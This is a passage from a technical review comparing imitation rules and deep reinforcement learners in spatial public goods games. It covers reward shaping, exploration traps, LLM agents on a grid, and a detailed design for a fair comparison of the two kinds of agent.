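4. The gain from cooperating is 1.25 × (3r − 5) − 2r = 1.75r − 6.25, which is positive when r is above about 3.57.

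In the main sweep, cooperation appeared from r = 3.6. For any share g of cooperators, the same steps give

gain from cooperating = r − 5 + g(1 − g)(r + 4rg − 5).

When g is zero, there is no bonus and the gain is r − 5 again. For r between about 3.57 and 5, the gain is negative when few agents cooperate, positive in a middle range, and negative again when nearly all do. Cooperation should therefore fall to zero if it starts below a tipping point, and otherwise settle at the upper end of the middle range.

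| r | Calculated tipping point | Calculated final share | Final share in the paper's illustrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 49% | 85% | about 85% |
| 4.0 | 34% | 92% | over 90% |
| 4.6 | 17% | 98% | about 98% |

The last two columns match closely, even though the calculation ignores where agents are. This suggests that the agents simply responded to the altered reward. The calculation is less complete at r = 3.6, where Yang and colleagues saw defectors form clusters after random and all-defector starts.

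The tipping point at r = 3.6 is just below one half, so success there depends on how many agents happen to cooperate in the first few rounds. This may explain a contradiction in the paper. The text reports that over 80% of agents cooperate from r = 3.6 upwards, but the table of 50-run results gives a 95% confidence interval of only 5% to 22% for the average at that value. That interval would result if 8 of the 50 runs ended near 85% and the rest at zero.

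The table's figures for plain GRPO are harder to accept. At r = 4.8 the interval runs from 15% to 77%, although the text reports almost no cooperation below r = 5. The interval cannot come from 50 runs, because the average of 50 shares between 0 and 1 cannot have a 95% interval wider than about 29 percentage points. The switch at r = 5 described in the text is consistent with the payoffs and the other papers.

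#### TUC-PPO

Here the reward is a weighted average of the ordinary payoff and the team reward. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours gets a team reward of r(n + 1)/5 − 1, and a defector gets none. If w is the weight on the team reward,

gain from cooperating = (1 − w)(r − 5) + w(r(n + 1)/5 − 1).

If no neighbours cooperate, the second term becomes w(r − 5)/5. Both terms then have the same sign as r − 5, so a lone cooperator gains only when r is above 5, whatever the weight. This calculation ignores the penalty for a low average team reward.

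The program adjusts w during training. When half the agents cooperate at r = 3.5, the paper's formula gives a w of about 0.52. Cooperating is then the better choice above r = 4.2 with one cooperating neighbour, 3.7 with two, 3.3 with three and 2.9 with four. In 50 runs per setting, cooperation took over in about one run in eight at r = 3.3, in a little over half at 3.4 and in almost all at 3.6. The observed switch lies between the values for two and three cooperating neighbours. Agents on a half-cooperating grid have two cooperating neighbours on average, so we would expect the switch to be somewhat higher, near 3.7.

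#### Where the rewards help

| Method | Cooperating pays above r = (nobody else cooperates) | Cooperating pays above r = (half cooperate at random) | Observed switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, MAPPO and GRPO | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MAPPO-LCR | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| LMFPPO-UBP | 5 | 4 | about 4.2 |
| GRPO-GCC | 5 | 3.57 | 3.6 |
| TUC-PPO | 5 | about 3.7 | about 3.4 |

Only MAPPO-LCR rewards the first cooperator in a population of defectors. With the other three altered rewards, a lone cooperator still loses at every r below 5, and cooperating is better than defecting only when enough others also cooperate. The untrained network supplies those other cooperators. If a population had actually learned to defect, these three rewards would give no agent an immediate reason to start cooperating.

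Adding a term to the payoff on which a learner trains is called reward shaping. The term can have a real counterpart, such as a subsidy or a fine, which is why Yang and colleagues present their penalty as an institutional rule. On that reading, their experiments are evidence that the fine works on these learners, but not that learners overcome a dilemma that defeats imitators. The imitators apparently played without the fine, since their cooperation begins at the usual threshold for ordinary payoffs. They might also have cooperated more if defectors had paid fines.

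### The same learners from a mixed start

The papers also compare the methods from a start where imitators have cooperators to copy, with defectors in one half of the grid and cooperators in the other. At r = 4.4, Yang and colleagues found that the share of cooperators settled at about 76% under the Fermi rule but fell to zero after roughly 100 iterations under plain MAPPO. With the local cooperation reward, MAPPO reached full cooperation before iteration 200.

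The plain learners defected, as their reward favoured, since each agent earned 0.6 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others did. But at r = 4.4, each cooperator adds 5 × (4.4 − 1) = 17 to the population's total payoff, so the imitators earned about 13 each on average, while the learners earned nothing.

The other papers found the same order at nearby values.

| r | Imitators | Plain deep learner |
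|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 57% | 0 (PPO, within 10 iterations) |
| 4.3 | about 68% | 0 (LMFPPO without the penalty, by about iteration 100) |
| 4.4 | about 76% | 0 (MAPPO, after about 100 iterations) |

At r = 4.3, the imitators' share rose to nearly 80% at around step 400 and then dropped before settling, so a shorter run would have overstated the final share.

Between about r = 3.7 and 5, imitators cooperate from a mixed start, but plain deep learners do not. Spatial reciprocity does not help the learners, because they judge an action by its effect on their own reward. In the MAPPO-LCR runs by Yang and colleagues, the spatial pattern disappeared quickly even when cooperation prevailed.

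### How learners get stuck

Q-learners with a fixed exploration rate never stop trying both actions. A policy-gradient learner explores only through the randomness of its own policy, which decreases as it learns. Policy-gradient learners can therefore reach a state that is very hard to leave, though not strictly absorbing.

A simplified learner that cares only about its immediate reward shows why. Let p be its probability of cooperating, z = ln(p/(1 − p)) the corresponding log-odds, Δ the gain from cooperating and ρ the weight of the entropy bonus. Training by plain gradient ascent changes z at a rate proportional to

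p(1 − p)(Δ − ρz).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the learner is undecided and about 0.001 when it cooperates once in a thousand rounds, so learning is 250 times slower in the second case. This is because an agent that hardly ever cooperates rarely finds out what cooperating would earn. The entropy bonus is supposed to prevent this, but the same factor multiplies it, so it also weakens as the policy becomes more certain.

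If cooperation later became profitable, a learner would need time roughly proportional to 1/p to bring p back to one half. A learner that cooperates once in a million rounds would need about 10,000 times as long as one that cooperates once in a hundred. The slowdown in the five papers may be smaller because they all use the Adam optimiser, which enlarges its steps when gradients are small.

Plain PPO does become this certain. *TUC-PPO* reports that all 50 of its plain PPO runs at r = 4.5 ended in exactly the same state, which is universal defection when r is below 5. None of the two million final choices was to cooperate, so the average probability of cooperating was probably below 1.5 in a million. At that rate, a 200 by 200 grid would produce at most one cooperator about every 17 iterations.

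A further difficulty with GRPO is that an agent learns nothing about the alternative when all eight of its candidate actions are the same, because their rewards do not differ. When p is 0.01, this happens to about 92% of agents in each iteration.

In the formula, z stops changing when it equals Δ/ρ. With ordinary payoffs, this gives

p = 1/(1 + exp((5 − r)/ρ)),

which is the noisy best response from earlier with K = ρ. With ρ = 0.001, such a learner has almost no noise, which fits the abrupt switch at r = 5. A larger ρ should blur the switch, and it does. Yang and colleagues found that MAPPO agents cooperated at some values of r below 5 once ρ exceeded 0.01, while a high ρ slowed the approach to full cooperation above 5. They compare the entropy bonus to mutation. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues without the penalty for defectors, cooperation appeared from r = 4.6 at ρ = 0.05. The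 formula predicts far less cooperation than that, perhaps because PPO programs commonly rescale advantages before using them, which changes how much a given ρ matters.

The same experiments offer some evidence that agents can get trapped in defection. At r = 5, agents with ρ = 0.001 ended in full defection and agents with ρ = 0.01 in full cooperation. Yang and colleagues conclude that too little exploration trapped the defecting population. They may be right, but chance could also have decided the outcome, because neither action has a higher payoff at r = 5.

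#### PPO-ACT's second phase

PPO-ACT is the only one of the five methods that does not change the reward, so its escape from defection at r = 4.8 looks like the strongest. At that value an agent loses 0.2 by cooperating, yet the whole population cooperated within 10 iterations of starting from all defectors.

The trained network explains how this started, because resetting the actions removes the cooperators from the grid but leaves the policy intact. According to Yang and colleagues, half the agents cooperated in the first iteration because of what the network had retained. A policy that cooperates half the time when no neighbour does, and more often when some do, would fill the grid with cooperators in a few rounds without further learning. So the agents began the second phase with their actions set to defect but with a cooperative policy, and they did not have to unlearn defection.

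It is less obvious why cooperation lasted. The agents may have got stuck in it. Once they all cooperate with near certainty, they defect too rarely to discover that defecting earns 0.2 more. This would be the same trap as before, with cooperation and defection swapped.

The 50-run results support this explanation. Runs ended with either everyone or no one cooperating, so the average share of cooperators is also the fraction of runs that ended in cooperation.

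| r in the second phase | Loss from cooperating | Runs ending in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 3.6 | 1.4 | 56% |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 4.4 | 0.6 | 82% |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 86% |

Cooperation was more common at r = 3.0 than at 3.2 or 3.6, although cooperators gave up more payoff at 3.0. Incentives alone would not produce this pattern, which suggests that much depends on the network each run inherited from the first phase and on chance early in the second. In one illustrated run at r = 3.0 that began with half the agents cooperating, all agents cooperated from iteration 2 to 5, but defection then returned and was universal by iteration 27. Most of the 50 runs at the same r ended in full cooperation.

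Another possibility is that the agents learned to reciprocate. They give weight to future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.96, and the network takes neighbours' actions as input. If defecting makes neighbours less likely to cooperate in the next round, the agent may lose more than it gains. At r = 4.8, a neighbour who stops cooperating for one round reduces an agent's payoff by 2r/5 = 1.92. Defecting would stop being worthwhile if it made each of the four neighbours about 3 percentage points less likely to cooperate. At r = 3.0 the drop would have to be about 43 points, so reciprocity is a much harder explanation to support there.

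Plain PPO learners could have learned to reciprocate too, but they always defected below r = 5. This makes it less convincing that foresight alone led PPO-ACT's agents to reciprocate, though the first phase of training might have given them cooperative habits that reciprocity can build on. Researchers could test whether the trained agents are reciprocating or merely stuck in cooperation by placing a few permanent defectors among them. Stuck agents would start to learn that defecting brings higher rewards, while reciprocating agents would immediately stop cooperating near the defectors.

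### Language-model agents on a grid

Some researchers now place large language models on a grid, where they choose their actions after reading a description of the game. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment first run with human players. The grid held 625 agents with four neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. This is the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation b of about 1.43.

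From the second round on, the prompt showed each agent what it and its neighbours had chosen and earned. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues labelled the two actions "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Nine open-weight models behaved very differently from one another under the same rules. They continued with the model closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4.

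| | Humans | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Average cooperation, neighbours reshuffled every round | 29% | 24% |
| Spread between individuals (standard deviation), fixed neighbours | 17 points | 7 points |

Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did with the humans. But the agents differed from one another much less than people did, and after defecting they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to people.

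These agents do not have to copy anyone, so universal defection need not be absorbing for them. But the study did not test whether they could leave it, because the agents chose their own first moves and the population never started there. An escape would also be hard to interpret, because in this version of the game an agent surrounded by defectors earns the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects. The prompt also described the models' neighbours as human, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report substantially affected the models' behaviour.

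An all-defector test would be easy to add, since the prompt already lists the previous round's choices. Experimenters could state that every agent had just defected and count how many cooperate next. They would need to give lone cooperators a negative payoff and check how the program handles unreadable answers. In this study, the program recorded cooperation after ten failed attempts, which could by itself have moved a population out of universal defection. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw no such failures with Llama 4.

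## Designing a fair comparison

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning methods for many agents can look better than they are because of the chosen task, the number of agents, reward shaping, an implementation detail or a lucky random seed. Comparing learning agents with imitators adds further problems because the two start, explore and gain experience differently. The steps below remove these differences one at a time.

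### Choose the question first

A claim that learners escape universal defection could answer any of three questions, and each needs its own start.

| Question | Start | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule create cooperation? | all defectors | cooperators become much more common than random switching alone would make them |
| Can it spread cooperation? | a block of cooperators among defectors | the block grows |
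| Can it keep cooperation? | a random half of agents cooperate | cooperators remain at the end |

The answers can differ. At r = 4.4, imitators without mutation can spread and keep cooperation but never create it.

Researchers should state the results they expect and choose the measures and values of r before the first run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists running an experiment without a hypothesis and then searching for a measure on which one's own method wins among the field's common errors. The choice of test cases can also change the result. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published results for two algorithms on 14 scenarios from the video game StarCraft. One algorithm was clearly better over all 14, but the two performed equally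 well on a plausible selection of six. In the public goods game, a comparison at r = 4.4 alone would make imitators look more cooperative than plain deep learners, while one just above r = 5 could make them look less cooperative.

### Match the first round

An untrained network cooperates about half the time, even if every agent's recorded action is "defect". A test of whether learners can create cooperation must therefore start with policies that defect too.

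For Q-learners, the initial Q-value of defecting should be higher than that of cooperating in every row. The gap should be no larger than an agent would learn among permanent defectors, since a larger one takes longer to unlearn. For a network with two outputs, the last layer's weights can start at zero, with the bias for cooperating 5.3 lower than the bias for defecting. The network then cooperates with probability 0.5% whatever its inputs. If the method has a critic, the critic should first learn for about a hundred rounds while the policy stays fixed, because its random early estimates could otherwise push the policy in either direction.

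The other two starts need agents that behave differently from one another. If each agent has its own Q-table, the table can initially favour the action that the starting pattern assigns to that agent. Agents that share a network can begin by repeating their own last action 99.5% of the time, provided that action is one of the network's inputs. Even without learning, this second population drifts towards half cooperators, and would go from almost no cooperators to about 32% in 100 rounds. Running a copy of the population with a learning rate of zero shows how much of any increase in cooperation is drift.

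Researchers with existing code can also run a quick check by saving the grid after the untrained learners' first round and starting the imitators from that pattern.

Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known comparison of two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated running robot. They could match SAC's published average only by adding 10,000 random actions at the start. Some of the code examples included this step, but the original paper did not mention it. The random phase helped both algorithms. Without it, a properly tuned DDPG was at least competitive with SAC.

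### Match the rate of random switching

Because half of a Q-learner's exploratory choices are to cooperate, an exploration rate of ε = 0.01 matches a mutation rate of μ = 0.005 for the Fermi rule. Each population on a 200 by 200 grid then gets about 200 new cooperators per round.

Foster and colleagues gave all four of their rules the same mutation for a related reason. Without mutation, a copying rule is measured by its probability of ending in each uniform state, while introspection is measured by its long-run share of cooperators, and the two are not comparable. The program in *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules* makes it easy to give every rule the same mutation because it applies random switching before calling the selected rule.

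Policy-gradient learners have no fixed exploration rate, so the experimenter can record how often they are expected to take their less likely action in each round and use that number as the imitators' mutation rate in the same round.

Random switching can also destroy the cooperation under study. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, replicated Nowak and May's model at a temptation of 1.85. About 32% of agents cooperated without random switching, and 15% did when agents chose at random in 4% of updates. When they chose at random in 5% of updates, only 3% cooperated, and random choices alone accounted for 2.5 percentage points of that. A comparison should therefore report how much cooperation random switching produces by itself and include some runs in which agents switch at random much less often.

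### Give both the same reward

If the learners train with a bonus for cooperation, the comparison also needs a group of learners without the bonus and a group of imitators with it. Published comparisons usually leave out the imitators with the bonus. *GRPO-GCC* (Yang et al.), for example, gives the bonus only to its own learner.

The same bonus can affect learners and imitators differently. The local cooperation reward in *MAPPO-LCR* adds 0.75 for each cooperator in the group centred on an agent. A learner surrounded by defectors gains 0.75 from this reward by cooperating. Among imitators, a lone cooperator also gets 0.75, but so does each of its neighbours, because the cooperator belongs to their groups too. The bonus leaves the payoff difference between them unchanged, so it does not make the neighbours more likely to copy the cooperator.

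At a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has four cooperators in its group, while the defector facing it has one. The bonus shifts the comparison by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 in the cooperator's favour. The bonus should therefore help imitators spread and keep cooperation, but not start it.

A fair comparison scores all agents on the game's original payoffs, whatever reward they trained on. Zhang and Zhao charged agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others, but left the charge out when measuring welfare, so the learners could not score better merely because the reward had changed.

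### Equalise information and experience

The network in *MAPPO-LCR* receives the share of cooperators on the whole grid, whereas an imitator sees only one neighbour's strategy and payoff. Seeing the global share can help all agents change strategy at the same time, which copying from neighbour to neighbour cannot do. The main comparison should therefore use learners that see only their neighbours, with the global share added in a separate set of runs.

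Sharing a policy gives learners another advantage. If agents cooperate by chance in 0.5% of rounds, a policy shared by 40,000 agents learns from about 200 attempts at cooperation every round, while an agent with its own policy learns from one attempt every 200 rounds on average. A result that appears only with one shared policy therefore reflects central training more than individuals learning on a grid. If training a separate network for every agent takes too much compute, a useful intermediate case is 100 networks, each controlling 400 randomly placed agents.

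The run length also needs a justification. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends stating how an experiment's length relates to its question. In this comparison, runs must be long enough for learners to stop defecting when cooperation earns higher rewards. Gorsane and colleagues allow ten times as many steps for methods such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's actions, as for methods that reuse older experience. Here, it is simpler to give all agents the same number of rounds and extend the runs for every group if any group's behavior is still changing.

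### A worked design

The following design tests whether deep learners with the local cooperation reward escape universal defection in the five-group public goods game on a periodic 200 by 200 grid. Imitators use K = 0.5, and all runs last 20,000 rounds.

| Agents | Reward | Starts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule, no mutation | game payoff | all three | confirm the trap |
| Fermi rule, matched mutation | game payoff | all three | measure the effect of random switching |
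| Fermi rule, matched mutation | payoff plus bonus | all three | measure the effect of the bonus on imitators |
| Learners with matched first actions | game payoff | all three | measure the effect of learning |
| Learners with matched first actions | payoff plus bonus | all three | measure the effect of the bonus on learners |
| Untrained learners | payoff plus bonus | all defectors | repeat the usual published test |
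| Fermi rule, matched mutation, from the untrained learners' first-round grid | game payoff | that grid | give imitators the same first round |
| Random play | none | any | show what no learning looks like |

The planted block can be 20 by 20, which is 1% of the population. Six values of r cover both sides of the imitators' threshold near 3.7 and of the own-payoff threshold of 5.

| r | Gain from cooperating, game payoff | Gain with the bonus | Imitators from a random half |
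|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | −1.7 | −0.95 | cooperators die out |
| 4.0 | −1.0 | −0.25 | both strategies survive |
| 4.4 | −0.6 | 0.15 | both strategies survive |
| 4.8 | −0.2 | 0.55 | both strategies survive |
| 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | few or no defectors survive |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 | defectors die out |

The last column is for imitators without mutation or a bonus. The two extreme values of r serve as checks. At r = 6, learners that start by defecting should learn to cooperate. If they do not, their failure to cooperate at lower r means little. At r = 3.3, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff with or without the bonus, so lasting cooperation among learners would need another explanation.

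We expect imitators with a mutation rate of 0.005 to leave universal defection at r = 4.4. By the earlier estimate, they should produce an L-shaped group of three cooperators at least once every 40 steps or so, which gives them hundreds of chances to escape in one run. If they escape, then escape does not require learning. Repeating this part of the design with a tenth as much random switching would show whether the result depends on a high switching rate.

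A comparison should include agents that play at random, even if their result seems obvious. In Zhang and Zhao's study, agents that moved at random had a total welfare of 2,199, compared with 1,759 when only cooperators learned where to move. Without the random agents, readers might have mistaken the learned clusters for an improvement. Noisy best response is also easy to add as a control, and it is useful because Mangold and colleagues report that fixed rules can behave in qualitatively the same way as learned ones.

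#### Calibration and tuning

The Fermi program should reproduce known results before any comparison. With no mutation and a random start, about half the agents should cooperate at r = 3.98. Copying a baseline's numbers from another paper is risky. Gorsane and colleagues found that published scores for the same algorithm on the same task differed widely, even after accounting for software version and training time.

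*Robustness and fragility* shows that small differences in a program can change the result. In the Nowak–May replication, any one of three changes was enough to stop cooperation from emerging: removing self-play, updating agents one at a time, or raising the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to 0.1. At a lower temptation of 1.3, more than half the agents cooperated even with all three changes and 5% random switching. A replication should therefore cover easier settings as well as the one in which the original effect appeared.

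The copying rule also affects how many agents cooperate. In one demonstration in *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules*, about 90% of agents cooperated under unconditional imitation, but none did under four other copying rules, including the Fermi rule. Anyone making a claim about imitation in general should test at least two rules.

Each method should get the same tuning budget, and the learner without the bonus needs its own tuning. Patterson and colleagues point out that settings chosen for a complete method may not suit it after a component is removed. Tuning should use values of r outside the main test, such as 3.5 and 5.7, and select settings by how reliably learners find the action with the higher payoff. Selecting the settings that produce the most cooperation would bias the experiment toward the desired answer.

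### Repeats and measures

At fifty runs per setting, this design needs 5,100 runs, not counting random play. At the ten million updates a second used earlier, the 3,000 imitator runs take less than three days on one processor. Learners will usually take longer. If that is too long, a smaller design could keep fifty runs per setting but test only r = 4.4 and 6.0 from the all-defector start. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers with too little computing power to run a smaller experiment properly.

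Published advice on the number of runs varies. Gorsane and colleagues suggest ten training runs, while Patterson and colleagues warn against using only three or five and use 30 in their case study. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a test on Atari games in which, more than half the time, comparing averages from five runs showed improvements that did not exist. Small samples are especially uninformative for grid populations, which often end with everyone or no one cooperating. By the calculation used earlier for extinction, if five runs all end in cooperation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. With 50 such runs, it could be as high as about 6%.

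In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang and colleagues report some confidence intervals as undefined because all 50 runs ended in the same state, and they treat this as perfect consistency. A confidence interval for the proportion of runs that ended in cooperation would still be defined, and would range from about 94% to 100%.

Some standard summaries of learning performance are also unsuitable here. The survey and Gorsane and colleagues both recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of runs before averaging. If ten of 50 populations reach full cooperation and the rest reach none, the interquartile mean is zero because all ten successes fall in the top quarter. Gorsane and colleagues also recommend evaluating the best policy found at any time during training. On a grid, a population could then score well for a brief burst of cooperation that later died out.

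For each setting, report:

- the share of runs absorbed in universal defection and the time they took, for imitators without mutation;
- the share of runs that stayed below 1% cooperators throughout the second half, for agents that switch at random;
- the time at which cooperators first exceeded 10% and stayed above it for 1,000 rounds;
- the average share of cooperators over the last 5,000 rounds, from each start, with every run shown separately;
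- the share of cooperators when the learned policies are frozen and exploration is off.

The 1% limit is twice the share that random switching produces when a lone cooperator lasts about one round. If a run has not escaped by the end, its escape time should count as longer than 20,000 rounds.

The run is the unit of replication, because 40,000 agents that share a grid and perhaps a network are not independent observations. When Zhang and Zhao tested one set of trained policies several times, they averaged those tests before comparing training runs.

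Every group should start from the same 50 patterns, so that each comparison is between matched pairs. This requires separate random-number streams for the starting pattern and the agents' choices. With one stream, a larger network uses more random numbers during its set-up, so the same seed produces a different grid. The main comparisons should also be named in advance. If there are four, testing each at the 1.25% level keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less.

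### What the results would mean

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Learners and imitators with matched mutation both leave universal defection | A supply of new cooperators is enough for escape |
| Untrained learners escape, but learners that start by defecting do not | The random first round caused the escape |
| Learners escape with the bonus but not without it | The bonus changed which action pays |
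| Learners on the game payoff escape only above r = 5 | They follow their own reward, which imitators ignore |
| Learners on the game payoff escape below r = 5, and cooperation lasts with exploration off | Learning itself sustains cooperation in the dilemma, perhaps through reciprocity |
| Learners keep cooperation from a random half but never create it | The outcome depends on the start, as it does for imitators |
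| A planted block grows among imitators but dissolves among learners | Clustering protects the imitators only |
| Shared policies escape but separate ones do not | Pooled experience or simultaneous change caused the escape |
| Learners that start by defecting stay there at r = 6 | The runs are too short or exploration is too rare |

Several patterns can occur together. For example, learners might escape at r = 4.4 only if they have both the bonus and an untrained network, in which case neither explains the result alone. The fifth pattern would be the strongest evidence for learning, but it would still need the test with permanent defectors described earlier to distinguish agents that reciprocate from agents that are stuck in cooperation.

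### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| An untrained policy stands in for universal defection | About half the agents cooperate in the first round at every r |
| The reward makes cooperation pay | The switch to cooperation moves when the bonus changes size |
| Exploration accounts for the cooperators | Their share rises in proportion to the exploration rate and vanishes when exploration stops |
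| The imitation program contains hidden mutation | Runs without mutation leave universal defection |
| The groups differ in self-play, update order or the formula for K | The Fermi rule misses its known thresholds |
| The average hides two outcomes | It falls at a level that hardly any single run shows |
| The runs are too short | Doubling their length changes the ranking |
| The researchers chose the best moment or the best seeds | Reported cooperation exceeds the final average over all runs |
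| The researchers dropped failed runs | The number of runs differs between settings |

Patterson and colleagues showed how choosing seeds affects results. When they kept only the best five of 30 runs for each algorithm, their curves came closer to the published ones than when they used all 30. They selected runs this way only to reproduce the earlier result, and they call such selection bad practice.

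### Differences that remain

No conversion makes a time step equivalent for imitating and learning agents. An imitator gets about one chance to copy per Monte Carlo step, whereas PPO may update the shared network several times per training iteration, using every agent's experience. *GRPO-GCC* concludes that learning models converge faster than imitators, but its curves compare training iterations with imitation steps. Counting rounds played is a reasonable convention for setting run length, but it can't establish which kind of agent is faster overall.

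Imitators and learners also use different information by design, because only imitators need to know their neighbours' payoffs, as Zheng and colleagues note. Giving learners those payoffs as an extra input would narrow the gap. The payoffs can't be withheld from imitators, because the Fermi rule compares an agent's payoff with a neighbour's.

An imitator's next move depends only on the current strategies and payoffs around it. A learner's next move also depends on its Q-values or network weights, so two populations of learners with identical actions may behave differently in the next round. Even if imitators and learners start with the same actions, the experimenter must therefore still choose how likely the learners are to keep defecting. Repeating the all-defector test with initial cooperation probabilities of 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% for the learners would show how much that choice matters.
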